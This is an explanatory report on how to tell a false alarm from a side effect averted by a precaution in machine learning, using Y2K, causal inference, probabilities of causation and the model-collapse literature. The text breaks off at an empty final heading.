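# Telling false alarms from averted side effects in machine learning

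## Why a heeded warning can look like a false alarm

Developers train language models on text from the web, some of which contains questions and answers from the tests they later use to grade the models. Researchers warn that a model trained on such text will answer from memory, and its scores will overstate its ability. If a developer deletes the test questions before training and the scores turn out accurate, no one can tell from the scores alone whether the deletion prevented inflated scores or whether they would have been accurate anyway.

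Here, a *side effect* is a harmful change in a model, or in the measurement of it, that its developers did not aim for, such as the inflated score. A *warning* is a published prediction that a given practice will produce a given side effect. A *precaution* is a change in data, training recipe or evaluation that would prevent the side effect. Developers heed a warning when they take the precaution because of it. A *false alarm* is a warning whose side effect would not have appeared even without the precaution.

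Specialists in natural hazards use a simpler definition. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note on public warnings, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur after someone has issued a warning of it. This works well enough for storms because residents' precautions do not change a hurricane's path. If a hurricane that was forecast to make landfall stays at sea, the forecast was wrong whatever the residents did. Developers, however, can prevent the side effect that researchers predicted, so the simpler definition would count every warning they heeded successfully as a false alarm.

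Developers can take precautions at several stages of making a model. The *training data* are the examples from which a model learns. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large, general collection. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit the model to a task or a style of answering. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers then measure the result with a *benchmark*, a standard collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Its *test set* consists of examples that developers keep out of the training data, so that they can grade the model on examples it was not trained on. Deleting leaked test questions from the training data and writing a new test set are precautions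 against the same side effect, the first taken in the training data and the second in the evaluation.

### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

The preparedness paradox is that effective preparation tends to remove the evidence that it was needed. When people spend money to prevent a harm and succeed, later observers see little damage and conclude that the danger was small. Pandemic planning is a common example. If health authorities detect an outbreak early and contain it, there are no mass deaths to show that the spending was justified. Similarly, some people who live behind levees come to think that the land doesn't flood, and build on it.

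Calling a harmless outcome an instance of the paradox assumes that the preparation worked. But a developer who adds a useless filter sees the same accurate scores as one who adds a necessary filter, and harm can also fail to occur by chance. As Mackie points out, the absence of harm does not refute a properly constructed warning of a risk, just as fire insurance is not a mistake because the house never burns.

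During the COVID-19 pandemic many people called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", but that name belongs to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that a measure that brings much benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely anyway. The paradox arises because many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per thousand births, against 13.1 for mothers aged 40 to 44, yet the younger group accounted for 78 per cent of all births and so for about half of the affected babies. Rose's paradox remains even if we know exactly how much a measure helps, whereas the preparedness paradox is the difficulty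 of knowing whether it helped at all. The confusion is understandable because Rose also remarked that success in preventive medicine is a non-event and that grateful patients are therefore few, which comes close to the preparedness paradox.

A closer parallel is the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that leads people to act so that it does not come true. The sociologist Robert Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" in 1936. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes it as the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour of insolvency that sets off a run on a bank and ruins it. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Biggs, someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives the thing that property. At least some of the people involved must also misunderstand this sequence and think the belief merely reflected how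 things already were.

Both parts of the scheme also apply in reverse. Developers believe that a practice will produce a side effect, so they take a precaution, which prevents the side effect. The misreading is that the practice was always harmless and that the belief did not affect the outcome. Biggs separates the real sequence from the misread one with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different. The prophecy had an effect if, and only if, a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

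The self-defeating prophecy is narrower than the preparedness paradox in one respect, because the prediction must have caused the precaution. A developer who had read no warning might delete duplicate web pages to save computing time and remove most of the leaked test questions in the process. The accurate scores that follow would be just as hard to interpret as if the developer had acted on a warning.

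### The Year 2000 problem

The most familiar dispute over whether a warning was heeded or false concerns the Year 2000 problem in ordinary software. From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that reads 00 as 1900 miscalculates ages, expiry dates and interest, and during the 1990s experts warned that such errors could stop banks, power supplies and air traffic control at the start of 2000. Governments and companies repaired or replaced their systems, and estimates of the worldwide cost range from $200 billion to $500 billion. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), counted hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption in the first two months of the year.

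John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K coordinator, complained in a January 2000 interview that the repairs had gone so well that people now questioned whether there had been a big problem in the first place (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). He was describing the preparedness paradox, though he didn't use the name.

Critics answer by pointing to countries that prepared little. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, uses Italy as his main example. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. With months to go, the body's head estimated that 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Midnight passed across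 Europe without notable failures, even in Eastern Europe, where governments had almost entirely ignored the problem. Unprepared small businesses and schools elsewhere also reopened with few or no difficulties. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted, and that the owners of most systems should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

This outcome puzzled people who had worked on the repairs. The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary but found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, said in *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* that everyone was troubled by the question of how the late starters had managed it, although some would not admit it.

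Defenders settled on the explanation that late starters used repairs others had paid for. Thomas (2017), an engineer who had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K consulting, says in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that early customers pressed suppliers to correct their software and equipment, and later customers benefited from the corrections. Automated tools had meanwhile cut the cost of repairing a line of business code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. The Conversation, in *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, argues that people in South Korea and Russia, which had also done little, were protected even if they had made no preparations, because suppliers sent out their software patches worldwide.

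It is also unclear how little Italy did. Thomas cites figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a United Nations-backed body, which divided each country's Y2K spending for 1999 by its number of telephone lines. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, but Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, which is hard to call neglect.

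Quiggin considered and rejected the argument that countries which did little about Y2K were protected by repairs made elsewhere. First, the standard account of the danger required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, and it is not obvious how inspecting lifts in one country would protect lifts in another. Second, if countries could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, could have done as little as Italy.

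Koskinen's account largely resolves the point about devices. Engineers had worried that lifts would stop, tested them for about a year and found no problem, so a country that started late already knew it could leave its lifts alone. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure that listed the plant systems at risk and explained how to fix them. Late starters could use these findings even though the inspections had covered other countries' equipment.

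Quiggin's point about Australia is stronger, at least for any single country, but it does not extend to all countries at once. Koskinen argued that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the big banks and similar institutions would never have finished, and there would then have been much less repaired software to borrow. Italy's quiet new year is therefore good evidence about whether Italy needed a larger programme of its own. To call the whole warning a false alarm, one would have to know what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, and Italy's experience is poor evidence of that.

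Tests on unrepaired systems give more direct evidence on that question, and Thomas lists several. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The following year a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Some faults also went unrepaired and did harm. From January 2000 a laboratory system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

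Testing also showed that part of the warning was wrong. Much of the fear concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, which were forecast in late 1998 and early 1999 to fail at a rate of 2 to 3 per cent. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 per cent. Most of these chips did not depend on the date and would have kept working without a repair programme. Y2K covered several warnings, and the one about financial and administrative software was much better founded than the one about chips.

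Most of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Koskinen and the committee were judging their own work, Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin had publicly dismissed the scare before 2000.

### Why the distinction matters

People judge new warnings by the record of old ones. Thomas objects that Y2K has become a stock argument for ignoring experts on climate change, and The Conversation reports that anti-vaccination activists use it in the same way. To the extent that the Y2K repairs prevented real failures, people who argue this way are counting a successful warning as a false alarm. Research on natural hazards suggests that this mistake can affect how people respond to later warnings. According to Mackie, people who have lived through repeated false alarms sometimes reinterpret the next warning as harmless, though a single false alarm usually does not weaken their response if they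 understand why it happened. Similarly, anyone who estimates what share of machine learning researchers' past warnings about side effects were false alarms will get too high a figure if they include the side effects that precautions averted.

Developers use the record to decide which precautions to keep. Filtering training data takes computing time and staff, and it can remove useful text. A team that has deleted test questions for three years and has never seen an inflated score may reasonably wonder whether the filter does anything. If the filter was necessary, removing it will inflate scores, and the team may mistake the increase for progress.

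A team can also keep too many precautions. Quiggin observed that people who argued for comprehensive Y2K repairs ran little risk within their organisations, because they could credit any quiet outcome to the repairs. Those who argued for waiting would gain little if they were right and be blamed if something failed. A development team with the same incentives will keep filters and checks against side effects that would never have appeared, and will have fewer resources for preventing the ones that would.

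## The two comparisons that separate a false alarm from an averted side effect

Deciding whether a precaution prevented a side effect requires comparing two outcomes for the same model. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the developer takes the precaution and Y(0) the outcome if the developer does not, where 1 means the side effect appears and 0 means it does not. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. A developer who deletes leaked test questions and then gets accurate scores knows that Y(1) = 0. The deletion averted inflated scores if Y(0) = 1, but the warning was a false alarm if Y(0) = 0, because the scores would have been accurate anyway.

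The developer cannot observe Y(0), because the model has already learned from the filtered text. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which here is a training run. The practice of writing down both outcomes anyway dates to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to studies in which researchers observe who received a treatment but do not assign it.

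Holland described two ways around the problem. The "scientific solution" is to assume that a unit would behave the same way on another occasion. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on can reasonably conclude that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, unless the light has been going on and off by itself. The "statistical solution" is to give up on measuring the effect on a single unit and compare the average outcomes of a group that received the treatment and a group that did not. Hospitals whose staff act on computer predictions can do this with a holdout group of patients. They need such a comparison because a prediction can become less accurate when acting on it helps, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) showed.

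Machine learning researchers can get unusually close to the scientific solution because they can train a small model twice. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pretraining runs that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one received an extra passage of 194 tokens (words or pieces of words). Any later difference between the two came from that passage. But the experiment took 32 runs, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers can afford to train the largest models only once. For those models, researchers have to infer Y(0) from smaller models or from other developers' runs.

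### The second comparison and the five verdicts

Even if we knew that the precaution averted the side effect, we would not know whether the warning led the developer to take it, because the developer might have taken it anyway. Let T(1) be whether the developer takes the precaution when there is a published warning, and T(0) whether the developer takes it when there is none. The claim that a developer averted a side effect by heeding a warning requires both Y(0) = 1 and T(0) = 0. Both are counterfactuals, and each needs its own evidence.

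When a predicted side effect is missing from the published results, the answers lead to four verdicts:

| Verdict | Would the side effect have appeared without the precaution? | Is it in the finished model? | Would the developer have taken the precaution without the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No | No | Yes or no |
| Averted because the developer heeded the warning | Yes | No | No |
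| Averted by a practice adopted for other reasons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Present but undetected, or smaller than warned | Usually yes | Yes | Yes or no |

The fifth verdict is *undecided*, for cases in which the evidence does not supply an answer that the other verdicts need.

A developer can act on a false alarm. If a team builds a filter because of a warning, but the scores would have been accurate without the filter, the warning changed the team's behaviour but didn't prevent a side effect. Memos and interviews that tie a precaution to a warning are therefore evidence about T(0), but they don't establish Y(0).

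Developers delete duplicate web pages to save computing time. If this also prevents inflated scores, the researchers who predicted the inflation were right, but their warning made no difference. Only Y(0) is needed to find out how often such predictions are false alarms. T(0) is needed to judge how much good it does to publish them.

A side effect can also be present without anyone noticing. A filter for exact copies of test questions will miss reworded ones, and people will mistake the inflated scores for ability until someone writes a new test. Or the side effect may be real but smaller than researchers predicted. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where the worry is that outsiders can extract personal data from a model. Researchers often estimate this risk by fine-tuning a finished model on private text several times over, because adding the text to pretraining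 would be too expensive. Repeated passes make a model memorise more, whereas models typically forget text they saw once, early in pretraining. The fine-tuning tests therefore tend to overstate how much a pretrained model will leak. A warning based on them would be wrong about the size of the leak, but it would be a false alarm only if there were no leak.

Undecided cases should stay in their own category until someone finds evidence about Y(0). They resemble false alarms because nobody has found the side effect in either, but a developer who has never trained without the filter has no evidence that the filter is unnecessary.

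### Different verdicts at different scales

A warning can be right about large models even if it is wrong about small ones. Suppose each leaked test question occurs once in the training data, and a small model forgets it while a large one retains it. Then Y(0) = 0 for the small model and Y(0) = 1 for the large one. If a team trains the small model without a filter and sees no side effect, it would be wrong to conclude that the large model doesn't need a filter.

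There is evidence that memorisation depends on size in this way. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the difference between how well a model predicts a piece of text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text otherwise. In the Pythia models, a family that comes in several sizes, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models, and could be predicted from the smaller ones. Other side effects may be harder to predict from smaller models. König and colleagues note that some behaviours emerge only above a certain size, and no experiment below that size can reveal them.

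Small training runs can be misleading even on ordinary questions of data quality. Developers routinely compare training sets by training a small model on each. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 training sets using a model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and again using a carefully tuned model with 1 billion. When the small model was trained with a common learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the two rankings disagreed severely. In one comparison at the smaller size, a dataset beat a version of itself with more duplicates removed, but a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the result. Removing duplicates is also a precaution against leaked test questions, so a team could reach opposite conclusions about whether that precaution makes the model worse,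 depending on the learning rate it chose.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals to the size of the training steps. When steps are very small, a dataset's value depends mostly on whether it pushes the model in a useful direction. With larger steps, the curvature of the error surface also matters and can outweigh the direction. Training the small model with a tiny learning rate raised its rank correlation with the large model above 0.95. These experiments measured general predictive quality, not side effects, so they show that small runs can mislead but not how often they mislead about warnings.

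A verdict should therefore specify the model size and preferably the training recipe it applies to. König and colleagues define an effect for one particular recipe, as the expected outcome with a change minus the expected outcome without it.

### Probabilities of causation

Comparing groups of runs shows how much a precaution lowers the rate of a side effect, but not which runs it protected. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2014) gives the example of Ann, who took a drug and died. In a trial of the drug, 30 of 100 people who took it died, compared with 12 of 100 who did not. Those figures would have helped Ann decide whether to take the drug, but they don't show whether she would have lived without it, which is what a court wants to know.

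The trial puts the probability that the drug caused Ann's death between 60 and 100 per cent. Only 12 in 100 people would have died without the drug, so it must have caused at least 18 of the 30 deaths. It may have caused all 30, if it would have saved the 12 who would have died without it. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range of probabilities, because no trial can show both potential outcomes for the same person.

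The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three *probabilities of causation* in 1999 for questions of this type. Applied to a precaution and the absence of a side effect, they are:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the side effect would have appeared without the precaution, given a run that had the precaution and shows no side effect.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the precaution would have prevented the side effect, given a run that lacked the precaution and shows the side effect.
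- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the share of all runs in which the side effect would appear without the precaution and would not appear with it.

When people ask whether a quiet run was an averted side effect or a false alarm, they are arguing about the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, worked out how narrowly data can bound it. Let p0 be the rate of the side effect in runs without the precaution and p1 the rate in comparable runs with it. The share of runs that the precaution protects is at least p0 − p1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. Dividing both limits by 1 − p1, the share of runs with the precaution that have no side effect, gives the range for the probability of necessity. Dividing them by p0 instead gives the range for the probability of sufficiency.

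These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. Only more data or further assumptions can narrow them.

### A worked example with 100 runs

Suppose a side effect appears in 30 per cent of runs without a precaution and in 5 per cent of comparable runs with it. Of 100 runs with the precaution, 95 show no side effect. Without the precaution, about 30 of the same 100 runs would have shown it. We do not know whether the 5 runs that show it with the precaution are among those 30.

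| What happens to the run | Runs, if the 5 are among the 30 | Runs, if none of the 5 is among the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect only without the precaution (averted) | 25 | 30 |
| Side effect with or without the precaution | 5 | 0 |
| Side effect only with the precaution | 0 | 5 |
| No side effect either way (false alarm) | 70 | 65 |

The precaution therefore averted the side effect in 25 to 30 of the 95 quiet runs, and the other 65 to 70 would have been quiet without it. The probability of necessity is between 26 and 32 per cent.

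The higher figure is possible only if the precaution causes the side effect in some runs. This can happen, for example, when a developer replaces a test set that had not leaked with a new one whose questions turn out to be in the training data. If the precaution never causes the side effect, the number of averted side effects is exactly 25. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. Experiments can sometimes refute it, but they cannot prove that it holds for every run.

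In this example, the precaution cuts the rate of the side effect to a sixth. The probability of sufficiency is at least 83 per cent, so most developers who skipped the precaution and were harmed would have avoided the harm by taking it. As in Rose's prevention paradox, any one developer who took the precaution and saw no side effect would probably have been fine without it, but this is no reason for developers as a group to drop it.

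Side effects also come in degrees. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that sharp bounds can be written as explicit formulas for any number of treatments and outcomes. Suppose that without the precaution, 20 runs in 100 have slightly inflated scores and 10 have badly inflated ones. With the precaution, 5 have slightly inflated scores and none has badly inflated ones. The precaution spared 10 runs from badly inflated scores. Between 5 and 10 of those runs ended with accurate scores, because up to 5 may have ended with slightly inflated ones.

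We also need T(0) to find how many side effects developers averted because they heeded the warning. Suppose the precaution never causes the side effect, so that it averted 25. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the developers who took it would have done so without the warning. If those developers were as much at risk as the rest, the warning accounts for 60 per cent of the 25, or 15 averted side effects. Developers would have averted the other 10 anyway, because they had other reasons to take the precaution.

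*Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) derives the general formula for causes that act through an intermediate event. That formula multiplies two shares in the same way. One of the paper's examples is the lawsuit alleging that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants, where the question was whether race led to rejections through lower personality ratings. In this report, the warning is the cause and the precaution is the intermediate event.

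The formula requires that a developer's readiness to take the precaution be independent of how the developer's model would respond to it. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a strong assumption that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee. It could easily fail here, because developers with the most duplicated data have the most reason to delete duplicates to save computing time, and they may also have the most leaked test questions. If 20 of the 25 averted side effects were theirs, the warning would account for only 5. Without the independence assumption, the warning could account for any number from 0 to 25.

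Data on the intermediate step can sometimes narrow the range. Dawid and colleagues worked out a case in which the drug acts only through a measurable change in the body. Trial data on that change lowered the upper limit for Ann from 100 to 76 per cent and left the lower limit at 60. Their calculation also assumes that nothing else influences both that change and the outcome.

### When the runs are not comparable

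The range of 25 to 30 depends on the assumption that runs without the precaution show what would have happened to the runs with it. Tian and Pearl call this *exogeneity*, and König and colleagues use a closely related condition called *exchangeability*. The assumption fails if developers who take the precaution have a different risk from those who don't. Suppose the developers with the dirtiest data are the ones who filter, and 60 per cent of their runs would have had inflated scores without it. The filter then averted between 55 and 60 side effects per 100 runs, about twice the original estimate. If the developers who filter are instead careful teams with a risk of 10 per cent, the filter averted between 5 and 10.

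Combining observed runs with experiments can correct the error. Suppose 100 developers filter and 100 do not, and re-runs of a random sample show that 45 per cent of all 200 models, or 90, would have inflated scores without filtering. The developers who don't filter account for 30 of these, so the other 60 must belong to those who do.

Tian and Pearl apply the same reasoning to an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people who took the drug died, against 14 in 1,000 who did not, which suggests that the drug caused an eighth of the deaths among its users. Outside the trial, where people chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Both sets of figures are needed to conclude that the two users who died would have lived without the drug. Based on the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it, and the 28 non-users who died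 already account for all of those deaths.

Training runs are often hard to compare because they date from different periods. König and colleagues observe that newer models need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, partly because of better designs and partly, it seems, because developers increasingly train on data that resemble the benchmarks. If most unfiltered runs are old and most filtered ones are recent, the comparison mixes the effect of the filter with everything else that changed. Tian and Pearl caution that their bounds can guide decisions only where the underlying causes stay constant. They thought this assumption reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy, and it is also less reasonable for training recipes that change every few months.

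There may also be no runs without the precaution. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports on leading image generators, from April 2025 to April 2026, and found the same four training stages in every one. If a precaution becomes part of such a shared recipe, nobody can estimate p0 from current models. But developers who share these stages still differ in how they filter data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains among language models is proprietary, and inferred that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. Precautions therefore probably still vary somewhat, though developers may not disclose the differences.

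When runs share methods, each one also adds less evidence. If five laboratories contribute 20 runs each, and each laboratory's recipe decides whether the side effect appears, the 100 runs amount to 5 observations. A change in one laboratory's recipe can then move the rate by 20 percentage points. Language models seem to share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

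### When developers influence one another

Writing Y(0) and Y(1) for one developer assumes that the outcome does not depend on what other developers do. This is half of what Rubin called the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. The other half, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains, is that a treatment has the same effect however someone came to receive it. This can also fail, because a team that deletes duplicates to save computing time may use a looser filter than one looking for test questions. The precaution a team would have taken anyway may therefore not be the one that worked.

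Influence between developers is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude to improve their own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. A side effect in the original model, or a precaution that removed one, can then affect the model trained on its outputs.

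Y(0) then no longer has a single value. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) handles this by making each unit's potential outcomes depend on the treatments of all units. With two developers, each has four potential outcomes instead of two, and with ten developers, each has 1,024. Researchers can look for such influence within one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) places many experiments in a single run and treats them as independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution whichever others are present. It also proposes a test for common violations. To test a whole industry this way, someone would have to make companies take or skip precautions on request.

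Influence usually makes a precaution look less useful than it is. For example, some developers who do no filtering may train on a public dataset that someone else has cleaned. They count as runs without the precaution, and their accurate scores lower p0. The observed rate might be 30 per cent when it would be 45 per cent if nobody had cleaned anything. The figure of 25 to 30 averted side effects is then a fair estimate of how many more would have occurred if one developer at a time had stopped filtering. If all of them had stopped, the figure would be 40 to 45. The dispute over Italy and the Year 2000 problem was about the same difference.

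Copying complicates T(0) in a similar way. Suppose one laboratory filters its data because of a warning and publishes its recipe, and a second laboratory adopts the recipe without having heard of the warning. Staff at the second laboratory would truthfully say they filter because it is standard practice, and an investigator might count them among the 40 per cent who would have acted anyway. But without the warning, the first laboratory would not have filtered, and the second would have had no filter to copy.

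## Evidence from theory: the prediction of model collapse

Theory can provide evidence about Y(0), the outcome without the precaution, even if nobody has trained a model without it. Researchers describe training in simplified mathematics, leave out the precaution and derive the outcome. The best-known warning of this kind in machine learning concerns *model collapse*, the idea that models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation.

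Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the warning in a 2023 preprint and published it in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They asked what would happen to future versions of GPT if language models wrote much of the text on the web and developers kept collecting it as training data. They concluded that indiscriminate training on *synthetic data*, meaning data produced by a model, causes irreversible defects. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, which statisticians call the *tails* of a distribution. In late collapse, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

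As a precaution, the paper also recommended that developers preserve their access to the original human-written data and keep collecting new data that language models did not write. It added that companies could share information about which text on the web came from models.

Popular accounts of the warning were often simpler. In *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Science News reported that researchers thought using AI to train future AIs "could be disastrous" if it continued unchecked. Scientific American had written in 2023 that AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model trained on it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) quote that line as an example of how the popular account had departed from the research.

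### How repeated fitting loses information

The simplest case is a list of words with fixed frequencies. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human writing, and each model learns its frequencies from a sample of 500 words. The word has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the first model gives it a probability of zero and never produces it, so a second model trained only on the first one's output cannot learn it. Common words can disappear in the same way, but it takes longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its frequency in the original text.

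Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A Gaussian is described completely by its mean and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, so "training a model" only requires estimating two numbers:

1. Draw 100 points from the real distribution and calculate their mean and variance. These two numbers are the first model.
2. Draw 100 new points from the first model and discard the real ones.
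3. Calculate the mean and variance of the new points. These are the second model.
4. Repeat, using only the newest points each time.

The estimates of the variance are correct on average, but each is somewhat too high or too low by chance. The next generation starts from that estimate, so the errors compound. Repeatedly multiplying a quantity by random factors that average 1 tends to shrink it, much as a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. With 100 points per generation, the standard deviation typically falls to about 60 per cent of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1 per cent after 1,000. Larger samples slow the shrinkage but don't stop it.

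The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates it from a sample centred on the previous estimate. Averaged over many repeats of the experiment, the squared distance from the true mean grows by a hundredth of the original variance each generation, without limit. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution becomes infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the second result comes from the drifting mean, so the growing distance doesn't measure the loss of rare cases.

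The proofs hold for an unlimited number of generations, but developers care about the next few. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that total collapse in the word-frequency example would take a number of generations proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its *entropy*, a measure of its variety. Since there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they concluded that developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

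That estimate treats all text as one large sample. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers what a model learns about the next word after a particular sequence of words. Most long sequences are rare, so a model sees few examples of what follows each one. If there are n examples per generation, the chance that two randomly chosen continuations differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. After ten generations, about 35 per cent of this variety is left with ten examples, and more than 99.99 per cent with a million. A model could therefore lose what it had learned about unusual contexts within a few generations while its average performance hardly changed.

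Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, however, the models' average error on real text in the 2023 version of the experiment rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's error. Shumailov and colleagues also found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, which is some evidence that one of their recommended precautions worked.

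### Replacing data and accumulating data

The proofs about words and Gaussians assume that developers discard their old data. Shumailov and colleagues' general scheme allows each generation to train on a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data, but for the proofs they set the shares of the last two to zero. The *Nature* article first misprinted this condition as excluding the newest model's output, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*. Seddik and colleagues proved that total collapse is certain under the same condition, but they called the condition unlikely in practice and treated it as a worst case.

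Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this assumption with a more realistic one, that synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. They used *linear regression*, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from real examples, then predicts the answers for the same inputs. The researchers add random noise to these predictions to make synthetic examples for the next model.

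Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples added in each generation and σ² the variance of the noise. When the inputs are independent and equally variable, and T is at least d + 2, the first model's expected error is

C = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

This is the error beyond the noise that no model could predict. After n generations, it becomes

- C × n if each generation's data replace the last
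- C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate.

An earlier paper by Dohmatob and two co-authors proved the formula for replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the one for accumulation. When data are replaced, each generation keeps all the previous errors and adds a new one of the same size. When data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the training data in generation n, so its noise moves the weights only 1/n as far. The error depends on the square of that movement, so the terms are 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms there are.

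With 10 inputs, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, C is 0.1. After ten generations the error is 1.0 if new data replace the old, and about 0.155 if the data accumulate. The next table gives the errors as multiples of the first model's error. It includes a third case, in which developers discard the real data but train each generation on a larger synthetic dataset than the last, so the amount of data grows as it does with accumulation.

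| Generation | Replaced by the same amount of synthetic data | Replaced by a growing amount of synthetic data | Real and synthetic data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Accumulating data keeps the error bounded because the real data stay in the training set, even though they make up only 1 per cent of it by generation 100.

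Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the error on held-out stories rose in every configuration, and by the eighth generation one model was writing invented words such as "possibilitant". When they let the data accumulate, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether later models preserved the original dataset, regardless of its source.

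The results for images were less reassuring. The researchers trained a series of models to generate faces, and the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The researchers also noted that an earlier experiment, with a different type of model and a much smaller dataset, had found fast deterioration even when data accumulated. Keeping the real data therefore protects well against runaway error, but it may not preserve less common features.

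### When a small synthetic share is enough

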